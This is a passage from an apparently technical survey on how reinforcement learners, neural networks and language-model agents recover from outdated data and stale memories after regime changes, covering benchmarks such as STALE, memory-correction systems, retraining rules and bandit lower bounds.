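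Without such knowledge, a system can learn from earlier changes. *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* (2022) models the sequence of regimes as a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next regime depends only on the current one. It does not fix the number of regimes in advance, and it includes a setting that makes staying in the current regime more likely. *Mining in Anticipation for Concept Change* condenses the stored data into a history of the concepts that have held. *Modelling recurrent events for improving online change detection* identifies the conditions under which knowing about recurrence makes detection more accurate, and how long the improvement lasts. All these methods need a record of regimes returning, so they can't help much when a regime changes for the first time.

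A forecast is useful only if it leads to better returns than diversity replay, which doesn't need one. On the walker, diversity replay had a higher mean return than even a perfect forecaster would get by choosing between recency and passive replay. On Cheetah, the perfect forecaster would do better than diversity replay. If permanent damage and recurring change were equally likely, it would gain an average of 92 points over passive replay, compared with about 35 for diversity replay and 29 for recency.

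A system could also avoid the choice by moving old transitions into an archive and restoring them when their regime returns, as methods with one model per regime do with saved models. It would then have to recognise a return rather than predict one, and the selector's detector missed some of the later switches in the recurring runs. A decisive experiment would mix lasting and temporary changes in proportions unknown to the agent, and compare a forecaster, an archive and diversity replay on bodies that were not used to set the thresholds.

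## Is removing the outdated data enough?

Systems usually act on beliefs derived from their stored data, such as network weights, value estimates, summaries and plans, rather than on the data itself. These beliefs remain when the system deletes the records they came from.

With exponential discounting, for example, the system with two actions stores only a running average for A, so it has no old data to delete. It still takes about 69 tries to switch to B after A's rate falls. If a system has recorded that A works reliably, deleting the 1,000 tries behind that lesson leaves the lesson but removes the evidence of how old it is.

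### Agents that failed with and without their old data

In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) tested whether clearing the buffer is enough. They ran the LoCA test on PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents that controlled a two-jointed arm from images. In this test, the reward at one of two end points falls, and the agent then trains only near that point. One version of each agent kept every transition. For the other, they emptied the buffer when the reward changed and refilled it with 50 episodes of random movement.

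Neither agent adapted in either version. With its old data, DreamerV2 kept overestimating the changed reward, even after it had trained across the whole space again. With the buffer cleared, it learned the changed reward correctly, but its reward predictions for the rest of the space became completely wrong.

Wan and colleagues list four reasons why an agent with a learned model may fail to adapt:

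- The agent updates its value estimates, which predict future reward, only for the place where it currently is.
- Its model predicts several steps ahead, so the predictions assume that the agent still follows its old policy.
- It trains on a large buffer, in which old transitions interfere with new ones.
- It uses a neural network and trains on a small buffer, so it forgets places it has not visited recently.

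An agent can fail for either of the first two reasons without storing any old transitions. Wan and colleagues showed this in a small grid world with three agents that updated a table after every step and kept no buffer. All three learned the original task about equally well, but only one adapted when the reward changed. It predicted one step ahead and updated its value estimates at randomly chosen locations. The second agent differed only in that it updated the value of its current location, so its values elsewhere still reflected the old reward. The third predicted two steps ahead, and its predictions outside the changed area were still based on heading for the old goal. Both unsuccessful agents mostly moved back and forth and earned no reward.

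Wan and colleagues also looked for a buffer that would avoid both interference and forgetting. They varied the buffer's size and sampling rule in a neural-network version of Dyna, the planning method from the maze experiments. The best setting combined a large buffer with extra training on rewarded transitions, but still produced a poor policy. With longer training, the network forgot the unchanged reward entirely.

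A linear version of Dyna did adapt. It describes each state by a few features out of many, so learning about one place barely affects predictions for others. It also learns from each transition as it arrives and keeps only a list of recently visited states to plan from, so it remembers which places exist without storing the rewards they used to give. Wan and colleagues concluded that deep agents would first have to overcome forgetting, but in 2023 the local-forgetting buffer eased that problem in similar tasks.

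### Networks that lose the ability to learn

DreamerV2's weights held wrong predictions. Weights can also slow recovery by making a network worse at learning anything new, in which case removing all the outdated data is not enough.

*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Nikishin and colleagues, describes agents that overfit to their earliest experience and learn less from later experience. They propose reinitialising the last few layers of the network at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer, which is the opposite of clearing the buffer and keeping the network. They report that resets improved performance across several algorithms and domains. Resets work there because the stored data still match the task. After a regime change, a reset network trained on a buffer that still contained outdated data would relearn the old regime.

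Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, measured the decline over much longer periods. *Plasticity* here means a network's ability to learn from new data. Losing it is different from forgetting, which is poor performance on old examples. They trained image classifiers on thousands of tasks in a row, and each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not become harder, and the network trained only on images for the current task, so stale data could not explain a drop in accuracy. Networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a simple linear classifier, or worse.

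A second experiment trained a network on image classes added five at a time, while continuing to train it on the earlier ones, and compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same classes. The incrementally trained network did better at first, but it fell behind after 40 classes, and with all 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, *continual backpropagation*, reinitialises a tiny share of the network's less-used units at every step. It performed best in the first experiment and eliminated the loss of plasticity in the second. A standard penalty on large weights also preserved plasticity over thousands of the two-object tasks.

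In another experiment, a simulated ant learned to walk while the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. The learning algorithm, PPO, uses recent experience and has no long-term replay buffer. It did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. Adding continual backpropagation and the penalty on large weights largely preserved its ability to adapt. But PPO alone also collapsed after about 3 million steps when friction stayed constant, so much of the decline would have happened without any regime change.

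More recent work gives less reason to think resets are a general solution. *FIRE* (2026) lists several changes that accompany lost plasticity, including units that stop responding and weights that keep growing, and notes that the loss also harms accuracy on unseen data. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) added controlled noise to three simulated control tasks. Methods that preserve plasticity made learning more robust on the two harder tasks, and their advantage grew with the noise in the agent's observations. At every level of that noise, resets alone did better than resets combined with layer normalisation, another common remedy. In the most difficult noisy settings, the main cause of failure was instability in the agent's value estimates, not a gradual loss of plasticity.

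If an agent still fails to adapt after its designer clears its buffer, the designer can train a fresh network on the same new data. If the fresh network learns faster, the old weights are part of the problem. Yang's comparison with a fresh dynamics model hints that this was true for the simulated walker, though it is unclear how much stale data that agent kept.

### Replacing one fact in a model's weights

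Ren and Wu (2026), in *Can an Agent Rethink What It Knows?*, measured how long an old fact survives in the weights when training uses only current facts. They stored the facts about a site or task, which they call its *scene memory*, in a small set of weights added to a 4-billion-parameter language model. Each test memory held four made-up facts: a drink, a fruit, a colour and a type of music. The model had to answer questions about them from its weights alone.

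In each test, Ren and Wu changed one fact and trained the model on the complete current list. The changed fact appeared twice in eight updates and eight times in 32 updates. Before the test, the memory had been through 32 changes, in which a fact changed and then changed back. These changes either alternated between the four facts or dealt with one fact at a time.

| Earlier changes | Updates | Changed fact correct (of 192) | Unchanged facts correct (of 576) | Old value given (of 192) |
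|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 8 | 12 | 566 | 174 |
| | 32 | 190 | 562 | 0 |
| One fact at a time | 8 | 14 | 546 | 166 |
| | 32 | 188 | 552 | 0 |

After eight updates, the model still gave the old value about nine times in ten, although no training example in the update contained it. After 32 updates, it no longer gave the old value and had retained nearly all the unchanged facts. The training kept repeating those facts, so the result doesn't show that the model would retain them otherwise.

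The starting weights also affected how quickly and how well the memory was corrected, even with the same number of updates. A memory prepared for the same length of time, but mostly on unchanging facts, gave the new value in 117 of 192 cases after eight updates. After 32, however, it had all four facts right in only 85% of cases, compared with 95% and 91% for the memories that had been through many changes. The experiment used only four synthetic sets of facts, so it can't show how many updates a realistic memory would need.

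### When a new fact does not mention the old one

An agent that keeps its memory as text can delete a record without retraining, but it first has to identify which record is outdated. TEPA looks for two records with the same key and different values. Suppose a user says that they cycle to work every day, and months later that they broke a leg playing basketball. An assistant should then stop suggesting cycling, but TEPA's check would miss the change because the two statements have different keys and do not contradict each other.

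*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls this an *implicit conflict*. It occurs when a new message, combined with general knowledge, implies that an earlier belief is false, although no message has denied or corrected it. The conflict may involve a single attribute, as when someone who lived in Seattle sets up utilities in a new Portland apartment. In a *propagated* conflict, such as the broken leg example, a change in one attribute invalidates a belief about another.

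STALE (a different benchmark from Murshed's StaleBench) contains 400 such scenarios, hidden in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. It asks three questions about each one:

- *State resolution* asks directly whether the old belief still holds: does the user still cycle to work?
- *Premise resistance* takes the old belief for granted: since the user cycles every day, can the assistant draw up a maintenance plan for the bike?
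- *Implicit policy adaptation* asks for help without mentioning either fact: can the assistant suggest a commute plan for this week?

The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the two types of conflict. LightMem and CUPMem are memory systems that use GPT-4o-mini to answer.

| System | State resolution | Premise resistance | Policy adaptation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
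| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0 | 3.8 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
| LightMem | 37.0 | 0.8 | 15.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMem | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |

Gemini-3.1-pro scored highest of the nine language models, at 55.2%. It usually recognised an outdated belief when asked about it, but in most cases accepted the same belief when the question assumed it. Nearly all systems did worse on propagated conflicts. Chao and colleagues tested models released up to March 2026, so these scores don't cover newer ones.

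Most of the failures occurred after the search had found the new evidence. LightMem retrieved that evidence for 77.5% of the premise questions but got 99.0% of those wrong. For the open-ended requests, it retrieved the new evidence 67.8% of the time and still failed in 78.6% of those cases. Its memory usually held both the old and new facts. When a new fact arrived, LightMem often found the old one nearby but classified the old one as needing an update in only 3.3% of those cases.

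Leaving an outdated fact in a model's input can cause errors even when the current fact is also there. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (14 billion) four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replace lower ones. With the current fact and three unrelated statements, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. Replacing one unrelated statement with the outdated version of the fact cut accuracy to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 and 87.8% for Qwen3, and in every error the model gave the outdated answer.

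This seems to conflict with Murshed's finding that visible dates nearly eliminate such errors. The results probably differ because Poikarayil and colleagues used invented updates, such as a new author for *The Marriage of Figaro*, while the outdated version often matched what the models had learned in training. If so, the models could draw the old answer from their weights as well as from the store. Even so, removing the outdated statement was enough to restore correct answers in this test.

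CUPMem, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, resolves such conflicts when new information arrives. A language model compares each new fact with older memories and decides whether to keep an old memory, mark it as stale, replace it or mark its current value as unknown. The system also searches related categories, so if the user moves to another city, it checks memories about their commute. When it answers a question, it treats only the active memories as current.

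CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, and most of the gain came from the two kinds of question that state the old belief. On the open-ended requests it reached only 37.5%, well below Gemini-3.1-pro without special memory. Marking a record as stale evidently does not ensure that the agent plans accordingly.

### Answers that depend on an unstated belief

Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, attribute this gap to answers that depend on an outdated fact without stating it. If a user has moved from Seattle to Austin, a list of weekend ideas may contain only places near Seattle without saying that the user lives there. A checker that extracts the answer's claims and compares them with memory then finds nothing to correct. With GPT-5.5 as the checker, this method found the outdated belief in 88% of direct questions and all premise questions, but in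 only 38% of open-ended ones.

The StateAuditor system also works in the other direction, starting from the facts about the user that have changed. It checks whether the draft answer fits the current value of each fact, and if it doesn't, a model rewrites the answer. In a later version, a language model also proposes specific changes from an old value to a new one, quoting both. Ordinary code then checks that both quotations occur in memory and that the new one is more recent.

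On the full STALE histories, Claude Sonnet 5's answers scored 39.5% before auditing, 68.6% with the earlier auditor and 73.6% with the later one. On the open-ended requests, the scores were about 56%, 66% and 78%. A control with the same evidence and the same number of model calls, but no proposed changes, reached 69.2% overall, so the later auditor's gain over the earlier one seems to come from naming the changes. The code check made almost no difference to accuracy. On a harder set of 120 scenarios, the later auditor gave no improvement.

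### Withdrawing what rests on a withdrawn item

StateAuditor repairs each answer separately and leaves the derived beliefs in memory. An agent could instead record which items depend on which others, and follow those links when one item no longer holds. *Truth maintenance systems*, used in artificial intelligence since the 1970s, apply this idea by storing the justification for each conclusion and retracting the conclusion if its justification no longer holds.

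In *PACMI*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use links between a language-model agent's notes to find which ones are affected when a record becomes outdated. Suppose an agent has a record that a hotel has rooms available, a claim based on that record and a decision that uses the claim. When the agent learns that the hotel is sold out, PACMI marks the record as superseded, the claim as needing verification and the decision as historical only. It leaves a similar note about another hotel active because that note isn't linked to the outdated record. PACMI deletes nothing, but the labels affect how high each item ranks in a search.

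In a test with 300 questions, PACMI made 3 errors and the best rival method made 29. Spreading labels accounts for little of this gap. Without it, PACMI made 11 errors, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). Removing a separate check for outdated assumptions in the question had a much larger effect, raising errors on the 100 questions with such an assumption from 3 to 50.

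Spreading labels had little chance to help in this test, because each case had only six old memories and the model saw five entries at a time, usually including the new fact. Human annotators also supplied the links, which always formed the same chain of three items. Wang and colleagues therefore tested what an agent can do with correct links, but not whether it could find such links in ordinary notes.

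There is good evidence against overwriting outdated data. A method that rewrote old memories in place identified every directly outdated record, but answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly because it had destroyed the earlier values.

### Why a correction needs the source

An agent that deletes its old records but keeps its summaries may no longer be able to correct those summaries. Kwon (2026) tested this in *Reclaim Evaluation* by planting an error in a simple calculation. A customer buys 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2, which comes to $46. The model reads that the pens cost $27 and arrives at a total of $55. In a new session, it receives only a short note from the first session and a correction saying that the pens subtotal is wrong.

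The two main models never recovered the right answer when the note contained the wrong total without the items and prices, but they did so in 99% to 100% of cases when it contained the items and prices without the total. Padding the first kind of note to the length of the second did not help. The correction identifies a faulty step, and the model can redo that step only if it still has the inputs.

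A note with only the wrong total can also be worse than an empty one. With an empty note, Grok 4.3 and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters both declined to answer. With the wrong total, Grok gave a wrong answer in 57% of cases and Llama in 17%. Four of the eight models Kwon compared had this problem, while the other four declined either way. When Kwon required a number in the answer field, as many software tools do, the six models tested gave the outdated total in 49% to 100% of cases.

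Kwon tested recovery from a planted mistake, but a system also needs its sources after a regime change. Suppose the two-action system has summarised its record of A as 930 successes in 1,100 tries, and then learns that A changed after try 1,000. It can't tell from the summary that only 30 of the last 100 tries succeeded, but it could compute this from the dated outcomes. So when space is short, deleting a conclusion that the system can derive again is safer than deleting the records behind it. This advice works best when the source is short and easy to identify. Recovery fell to between 49% and 88% when a weak language model wrote the source-based notes itself, but reached 100% when a strong one did.

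### Discarding too much

A system that follows every possible consequence of a change will also withdraw beliefs that are still true. Neither STALE nor PACMI's test can measure this error, because every STALE scenario contains a real conflict and PACMI's test has no downstream items that should stay valid.

Sun and He found that with the weaker GPT-4o-mini as auditor, accuracy on ordinary questions about past conversations fell from 60.0% to 43.3%. In a test with both real changes and harmless cases, the earlier version of their system wrongly treated valid facts as outdated in 5% to 58% of harmless cases, depending on the type. The later version reduced this to at most 5% and still detected 87.5% of the real changes. But it rewrote about 80% of the answers that needed no correction, mostly by adding a request for the user to confirm something. When limited to outright repairs, it rewrote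 3% of those answers, and its STALE score fell only from 73.6% to 72.3%.

How far a correction should spread depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If using a stale item does harm s and withdrawing a valid one does harm v, the system should withdraw an item when its probability of being stale exceeds v/(s + v). Suppose a chain of items follows one known to be stale, and each has an 80% chance of being stale if the item before it is, and can't become stale in any other way. The probabilities along the chain are 0.80, 0.64, 0.51, 0.41 and so on. If the two errors are equally harmful, the system should withdraw the first three items. If using a stale item is four times as harmful as withdrawing a valid one, it should withdraw the first seven. An item with independent support is less likely to be stale, so the correction should stop sooner there.

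Nobody has measured such probabilities for a working agent's memory, but an experiment could. Sun and He define an answer as dependent on a fact if changing the fact would change the substance of the answer. Researchers could apply the same definition to every summary, rule and plan by altering one stored fact and having the agent derive each item again from its sources. The items that change are the ones the correction should affect. Comparing them with the items the agent withdraws would show how many it wrongly keeps and how many it wrongly withdraws. The test cases should include branching links, conclusions with independent support, and changes that later reverse, as when a broken leg heals and the memory about cycling becomes useful again. Wang and colleagues also propose comparing correct links with links inferred by a language model and links corrupted on purpose.

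For neural networks, the corresponding experiment needs four versions of the same agent, one for each combination of keeping or clearing the old data and keeping or resetting the old weights. Researchers would train each version on the same new data and test it separately on what changed and what did not. Wan and colleagues ran only the two versions that keep the weights. The two with reset weights would show how much of the error that remains after clearing the data comes from the old weights, and how much valid knowledge a reset destroys.

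## How fast can recovery be at best?

Even a system that removes every outdated record, and every belief derived from one, cannot recover immediately. It still has to collect data from the new regime, try actions it had rejected, recompute its plans, and check its new conclusions before relying on them. Researchers have proved lower bounds on what several of these steps require. Like Lorden's bound on detection delay, these bounds hold whether a system discards, sorts or tests its old data.

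### Waiting for new data

Suppose the system with two actions learns that A's success rate has changed but has no information about the new rate, so the old record doesn't help estimate it. If the new rate is 0.3, the system needs about 81 new tries to estimate it to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, and about 323 to get within 0.05. A model with more unknowns needs more data. A linear regression with d coefficients, noise variance σ² and n fresh observations has an expected extra squared error of about dσ²/n, so fitting 50 coefficients takes roughly 50 times as much data as fitting one with the same expected extra error.

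For a neural network no such simple formula exists. If its designer retrains it too early, it fits the noise in a small sample, and if the designer waits too long, the outdated model stays in use. Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai (2026), in *When to Retrain after Drift*, propose a method called CALIPER that judges from the data alone when there is enough of it, without retraining any model. CALIPER starts when a change detector raises an alarm. It assumes that similar states of the process tend to lead to similar next states. After each new observation it does the following:

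1. It rescales the data collected since the alarm and pairs each state with the state that followed it. The latest pair serves as a test case.
2. It measures the distance r from each earlier state to the test state, as a multiple of the average distance, and gives the earlier state the weight e^(−θr). A larger θ concentrates the weight on close neighbours.
3. It checks that there are enough close neighbours. At the largest θ, the effective sample size (Σw)²/Σw² must be at least 3(d + 1), where d is the number of measured variables.
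4. For seven values of θ from 0 to 16, it fits a weighted linear regression to the earlier pairs, predicts what followed the test state, and adds the error to a running total for that θ.

CALIPER recommends retraining once these totals never rise as θ increases. When data is scarce, a regression on close neighbours has too few points to predict well. Once it predicts better than a regression on all the data, the sample is dense enough to show how the process behaves locally. A stream from five car sensors must supply an effective 18 neighbours, and one with 50 variables must supply 153.

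Fujiwara and colleagues compared CALIPER with retraining on a fixed number of observations after each alarm and with updating the model slightly after every observation. The table gives the mean squared forecast error of a Transformer, a common type of neural network, when ADWIN raised the alarms.

| Data | CALIPER | Fixed, 128 | Fixed, 512 | Fixed, 2,048 | Constant updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
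| Human motion capture | 10.96 | 17.24 | 20.92 | 12.11 | 22.08 |
| Simulated chemical plant | 1.82 | 1.95 | 2.06 | 2.40 | 2.38 |
| Car sensors | 2.07 | 2.25 | 2.12 | 2.07 | 1.87 |
| Simulated chaotic systems | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

Across four types of model and four data sets, with ADWIN as the detector, CALIPER had a lower error than every fixed size in eight of the 16 combinations. In the other eight, its error was at most 16% above that of the best fixed size. Fujiwara and colleagues' claim that CALIPER consistently matches or beats the best fixed size is therefore too strong. The result is still useful because nobody knows the best size in advance, and a bad guess can greatly increase the error. On the motion data, a simpler neural network retrained on 512 observations had 3.4 times the error it had with CALIPER.

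CALIPER's estimate does not guarantee that the retrained model will be accurate. The method needs a meaningful measure of distance, which raw images do not provide. It may also wait too long when the process is nearly linear, because a regression on all the data then predicts at least as well as one on close neighbours, no matter how much data there is.

Retraining isn't always worthwhile, even with enough data. In *Learning Debt and Cost-Sensitive Bayesian Retraining*, Katz (2026) derives the same threshold for retraining as that given earlier for withdrawing stale items. The threshold balances the loss from retraining a model that was still good against the loss from keeping an outdated one for another period. One such rule compared the deployed model directly with a continuously updated copy. In simulations, it did better than retraining every ten periods in all 24 settings with gradual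 change and in 15 of 24 with abrupt change. A version that relied on indirect signs, such as forecast errors, performed poorly.

### Trying rejected actions

The system with A and B faces a *bandit problem*, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between actions and sees only the outcome of the action it takes. Garivier and Moulines (2008) proved in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* that no learner can do very well both when nothing changes and when a rejected action improves.

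The proof compares two worlds that last T steps. In the stable world, B is always better than A, and the learner tries A a total of n times. The changing world is the same except during one of several equal stretches, chosen at random, when A is better than B. Until the learner tries A during that stretch, its observations follow the same distribution as in the stable world, so it behaves the same way. If there are about n stretches, each lasts about T/n steps, and the learner tries A about once in an average one. That is usually too few tries to notice the improvement, so the learner misses out on the better option for most of the stretch.

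The loss in the stable world is proportional to n, because each try of A has a cost, while the loss in the changing world is at least proportional to T/n. The product of the two therefore has a floor:

(loss in the stable world) × (loss in the changing world) ≥ C × T,

where C depends on the gaps between the success rates and on how easily single outcomes distinguish the two regimes. At least one of the losses must be √(CT) or more.

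For example, suppose T is a million steps and B's rate stays at 0.6, while A's rate is 0.3 except during one stretch when it rises to 0.9. A learner that tries A 1,000 times loses 300 successes on those tries, and roughly another 300 if it misses a stretch of 1,000 steps. A learner that tries A only 14 times loses about 4 successes on those tries, but it could miss a stretch of about 71,000 steps and lose more than 21,000. The best algorithms for stable worlds try inferior actions only about log T times, as the second learner does, so their loss can grow as fast as T/log T once the world changes.

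The loss from the earlier schedule for rechecking A also grows with the square root of A's recovery time, so it only doubles if A takes four times as long to recover.

Garivier and Moulines also showed that simple forgetting comes close to this limit. They modified UCB (upper confidence bound), an algorithm that adds a margin to each action's average, with larger margins for actions tried less often, and picks the action with the highest sum. Their version computes the averages and margins from a window of recent steps. If the designer knows T and the number of changes and sets the window accordingly, the loss exceeds the limit by a factor of only about √(log T). But if changes keep arriving at a constant rate, the number of changes grows with T, and so does the guaranteed loss, because the learner has to keep exploring.

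In one simulation, the best of three actions normally succeeded half the time. A weaker action's success rate rose from 0.4 to 0.9 at step 3,000 and fell back at step 5,000. Ordinary UCB detected the rise quickly because it had rarely tried the weaker action, so the margin it adds to that action's average for uncertainty was still wide. After the fall, it took a long time to return to the best action. If it had chosen the weaker action for all 2,000 good steps, that action's average would have needed another 8,000 tries to fall below 0.5, and only 5,000 steps remained. An earlier return depends on the best action's uncertainty margin being wide enough to make up for its lower average.

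*Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) cites a more general lower bound, of order √(NKT), on the worst-case loss over T rounds with N regimes and K actions. A known algorithm comes within a factor of about √(log T) of this bound.

### Many small changes

Counting regimes makes little sense when rates drift. In *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) instead limit the total movement of the expected rewards to a *variation budget* V. A fall in A's rate from 0.9 to 0.3 counts as 0.6 against the budget, whether it happens in one step or over 600.

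The worst changes for a given budget are those too small for the learner to detect quickly. Within a stretch of L steps, a learner cannot reliably identify an advantage of about 1/√L, so it loses about √L successes by missing it. Creating such an advantage in every one of the T/L stretches uses a budget of about T/L^(3/2). Setting this equal to V gives L ≈ (T/V)^(2/3), and the total loss is then about

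V^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

Making the horizon ten times longer multiplies this loss by about 4.6 if the budget is fixed, and by about 3.2 if the number of abrupt changes is fixed.

These limits assume that the change comes at the worst possible time, but they hold even when outcomes are ordinary. In Garivier and Moulines's proof, the success rates are fixed and clearly different, and only the time of the change is unknown.

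### Restarting without knowing the rate of change

Choosing the best window requires knowing how often the world will change. Wei and Luo (2021) removed this requirement in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*. Their method takes an existing algorithm designed for a stable world and restarts it when there is evidence that enough has changed. It also schedules fresh runs of various lengths, which start without past data and so retry actions that the main run has rejected. Apart from logarithmic factors, its loss grows no faster than that of a method tuned in advance to the number or total size of the changes.

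Not knowing the rate of change therefore adds little to the worst-case loss. The method still incurs loss when it explores, and each restart discards what the algorithm had learned, including what is still valid. A guarantee on the order of growth also omits constant factors, which can determine which method recovers faster over a few thousand steps.

### Recomputing plans

Even a system that knows exactly what has changed and needs no more data has to work out how its plans should change. *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning* (Papadimitriou and Peng, 2023) shows that this can take almost as long as planning from scratch.

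One theorem concerns a planning problem with S states, A actions per state and H steps per episode. An opponent repeatedly picks one action in one state and shifts some probability from one possible next state to another. After each change, the algorithm receives the new probabilities and has to estimate the best total reward achievable from the start. By the theorem, no algorithm can keep the average time per change below (SAH)^c for any fixed c less than 1. This holds even if the algorithm only has to distinguish a best total reward of at least H/4 from one of at most H/100.

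The theorem depends on the strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely accepted but unproven conjecture about deciding whether a logical formula with n variables can be true. The conjecture implies that, as the formula's clauses get longer, no method stays substantially faster than trying all 2ⁿ combinations of true and false values.

The proof uses the problem of deciding, given two collections of n sets each, whether any set in the first contains a set from the second. Under the hypothesis, this takes roughly n² steps, about as long as comparing every pair. Papadimitriou and Peng build a planning problem whose states encode the first collection, then load the second collection one set at a time, using a small number of changes for each set. The best reward is high only if some set in the first collection contains the loaded set. Loading all n sets takes only slightly more than n changes,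 so if the planner needed far fewer than n steps to update after each change, it would solve the set problem faster than the hypothesis allows.

The theorem relies on a worst case built for the proof, which Papadimitriou and Peng present as a warning sign rather than a prediction. Many real changes affect only a few nearby decisions. But the theorem suggests that restarting can be as good as updating, which is consistent with the results for the grid-world agents that corrected one value and left the others outdated.

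A planner can adapt to a new action much more easily than to a change in an existing one. After an action is added, it can update an approximate solution in time that depends on the horizon and the required accuracy but not on the number of states. A new action cannot lower the best achievable reward, but changing an existing one can. If a designer models a newly opened door as an extra action, the planner can account for it quickly, while a closed door may force it to recompute almost everything.

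### Trusting new conclusions

After a change, an agent may work out a new answer and store it for reuse. If it trusts the answer too early, it may replace one false belief with another. Zhou and colleagues, who studied vote counters as change detectors, also calculated how long a cautious agent has to wait before trusting a new answer.

Call a stored item good if it is right with probability at least r₁, and bad if it is right with probability at most r₀. The agent must keep the chance of starting to rely on a bad item below δ in each regime. It learns about an item only through audits, each of which shows whether one of its answers was right. The waiting time follows in four steps:

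1. Before relying on the item, the agent needs evidence that favours r₁ over r₀ by a factor of about 1/δ, or ln(1/δ) on a logarithmic scale.
2. Each audit of a good item adds KL to this evidence on average, so the agent needs about n* = ln(1/δ)/KL audits. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from Lorden's bound, with r₁ and r₀ in place of q₁ and q₀.
3. If the item is relevant to a share π of all queries, and the agent audits a share p of those, the audits take about n*/(pπ) queries.
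4. If the facts behind the item change at random at rate ν per query, the chance that the current regime has already lasted that long is e^(−νn*/(pπ)).

Zhou and colleagues collect everything except π into one number, the *certification load*:

Θ = ν ln(1/δ) / (p × KL).

The agent then has to bypass the item, and reason from scratch, for a share 1 − e^(−Θ/π) of its queries.

In one test, relying on a stored item helped only if the item was right more than 49% of the time. If r₀ = 0.49, r₁ = 0.95, δ = 0.05, every use is audited, and a change occurs once every 10,000 queries on average, then ln(1/δ) is about 3.00 and KL is about 0.513. The agent therefore needs about six audits, and Θ is about 0.00058.

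| Share of all queries | Average uses between changes | Share of its queries that must bypass the item |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.6% |
| 1% | 100 | 6% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 44% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 99.7% |

The rarest item usually changes before the agent has seen enough uses to trust it. If the agent audits only one use in ten, Θ is ten times as large, and an item that receives 1% of the queries must be bypassed 44% of the time.

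The share of queries that have to bypass the store depends on how demand is spread across items. If the item of rank i receives a share of queries proportional to 1/i^s, with s above 1, then for a small load Θ the share that has to bypass the store is about κΘ^(1−1/s), where κ depends only on s. At s = 2, the most popular item receives 61% of queries, and about 3% of queries have to bypass the store. At s = 1.2, the most popular item receives 18%, and about 39% of queries have to bypass the store. Better auditing also helps less when demand is spread widely. Cutting the load to a tenth divides the share that has to bypass the store by 3.2 at s = 2, but by only 1.5 at s = 1.2.

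The lower bound becomes exact only as δ approaches zero, and it assumes that good items are right with probability exactly r₁. Still, when Zhou and colleagues computed the exact performance of a test that restarts after each change, the bypassed share was within 6% of the formula in all 2,520 settings with δ at or below 0.03. Their practical method is slower because it doesn't assume that the agent knows its own accuracy without the store. In the test with the 49% threshold, it needed 33 audits to approve an item that was always right. Across five models, it answered 20% to 53% of queries from stored items, compared with 28% to 76% for vote counters, which don't wait for approval.

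### What advance information can change

Announcing each change removes most of the loss from exploration. The system with two actions can then retest A only after an announcement instead of checking throughout, and it loses about 2 successes if it retests with six tries. When the actions clearly differ, a learner can also restart a stable-world algorithm in each regime, so its loss grows with the number of changes times log T. But an announcement that something has changed supplies no data about the new regime. It doesn't reduce the computational bound either, since that bound already assumes that the algorithm knows every detail of the change. The limit on trust also stays the same, because the agent can withdraw an outdated item immediately but still has to audit the replacement.

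Knowing how different parts of the world are connected can relax every limit. If a weak motor changes only one number in a robot's model, the robot needs far less data to correct that number than to relearn the whole model. If B's success rate always changes when A recovers, the system can detect A's recovery without trying A. A planner can save computation if it knows that a change has only local effects. An agent can also store a procedure instead of its result. In Zhou and colleagues' database test with Qwen3-8B, the agent gave 1,290 stale answers per 10,000 queries when it stored answers and never withdrew them, and 95 when it stored the path through the database and followed it again for each question.

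Feedback about actions not taken also helps, though less under gradual drift. RegimeCouncil obtains such feedback when it scores answers both with and without a stored record. *Tracking the Best Expert in Non-stationary Stochastic Environments* (Wei, Hong and Lu, 2017) shows that a learner that sees the outcome of every action can keep its loss below a constant if the number of regimes and the total noise are bounded, whereas a learner that sees only the outcomes of the actions it takes loses on the order of √T after abrupt changes, even without noise. Under gradual drift, the loss can grow with the cube root of T even for a learner that sees every outcome.

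Recurring regimes reduce the need for new data the most. About six tries are enough to tell whether A's rate is 0.3 or 0.9, while estimating an unknown rate to within 0.1 can take 81 tries. A planner can also save its solution for each regime and reuse it. This works when there are few regimes, but a building with 20 doors that open and close independently has more than a million possible regimes.

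A learner still has to explore when an earlier regime returns. In Garivier and Moulines's changing world, A returns to its original rate, and the bound holds even for a learner that knows both of A's possible rates. The learner has to try A to find out which rate applies, just as Dyna-Q had to revisit the right-hand side of its maze to find the shortcut. Knowing when changes happen would reduce how much it has to explore. For example, if A recovers every Monday, the learner needs to check it only once a week.
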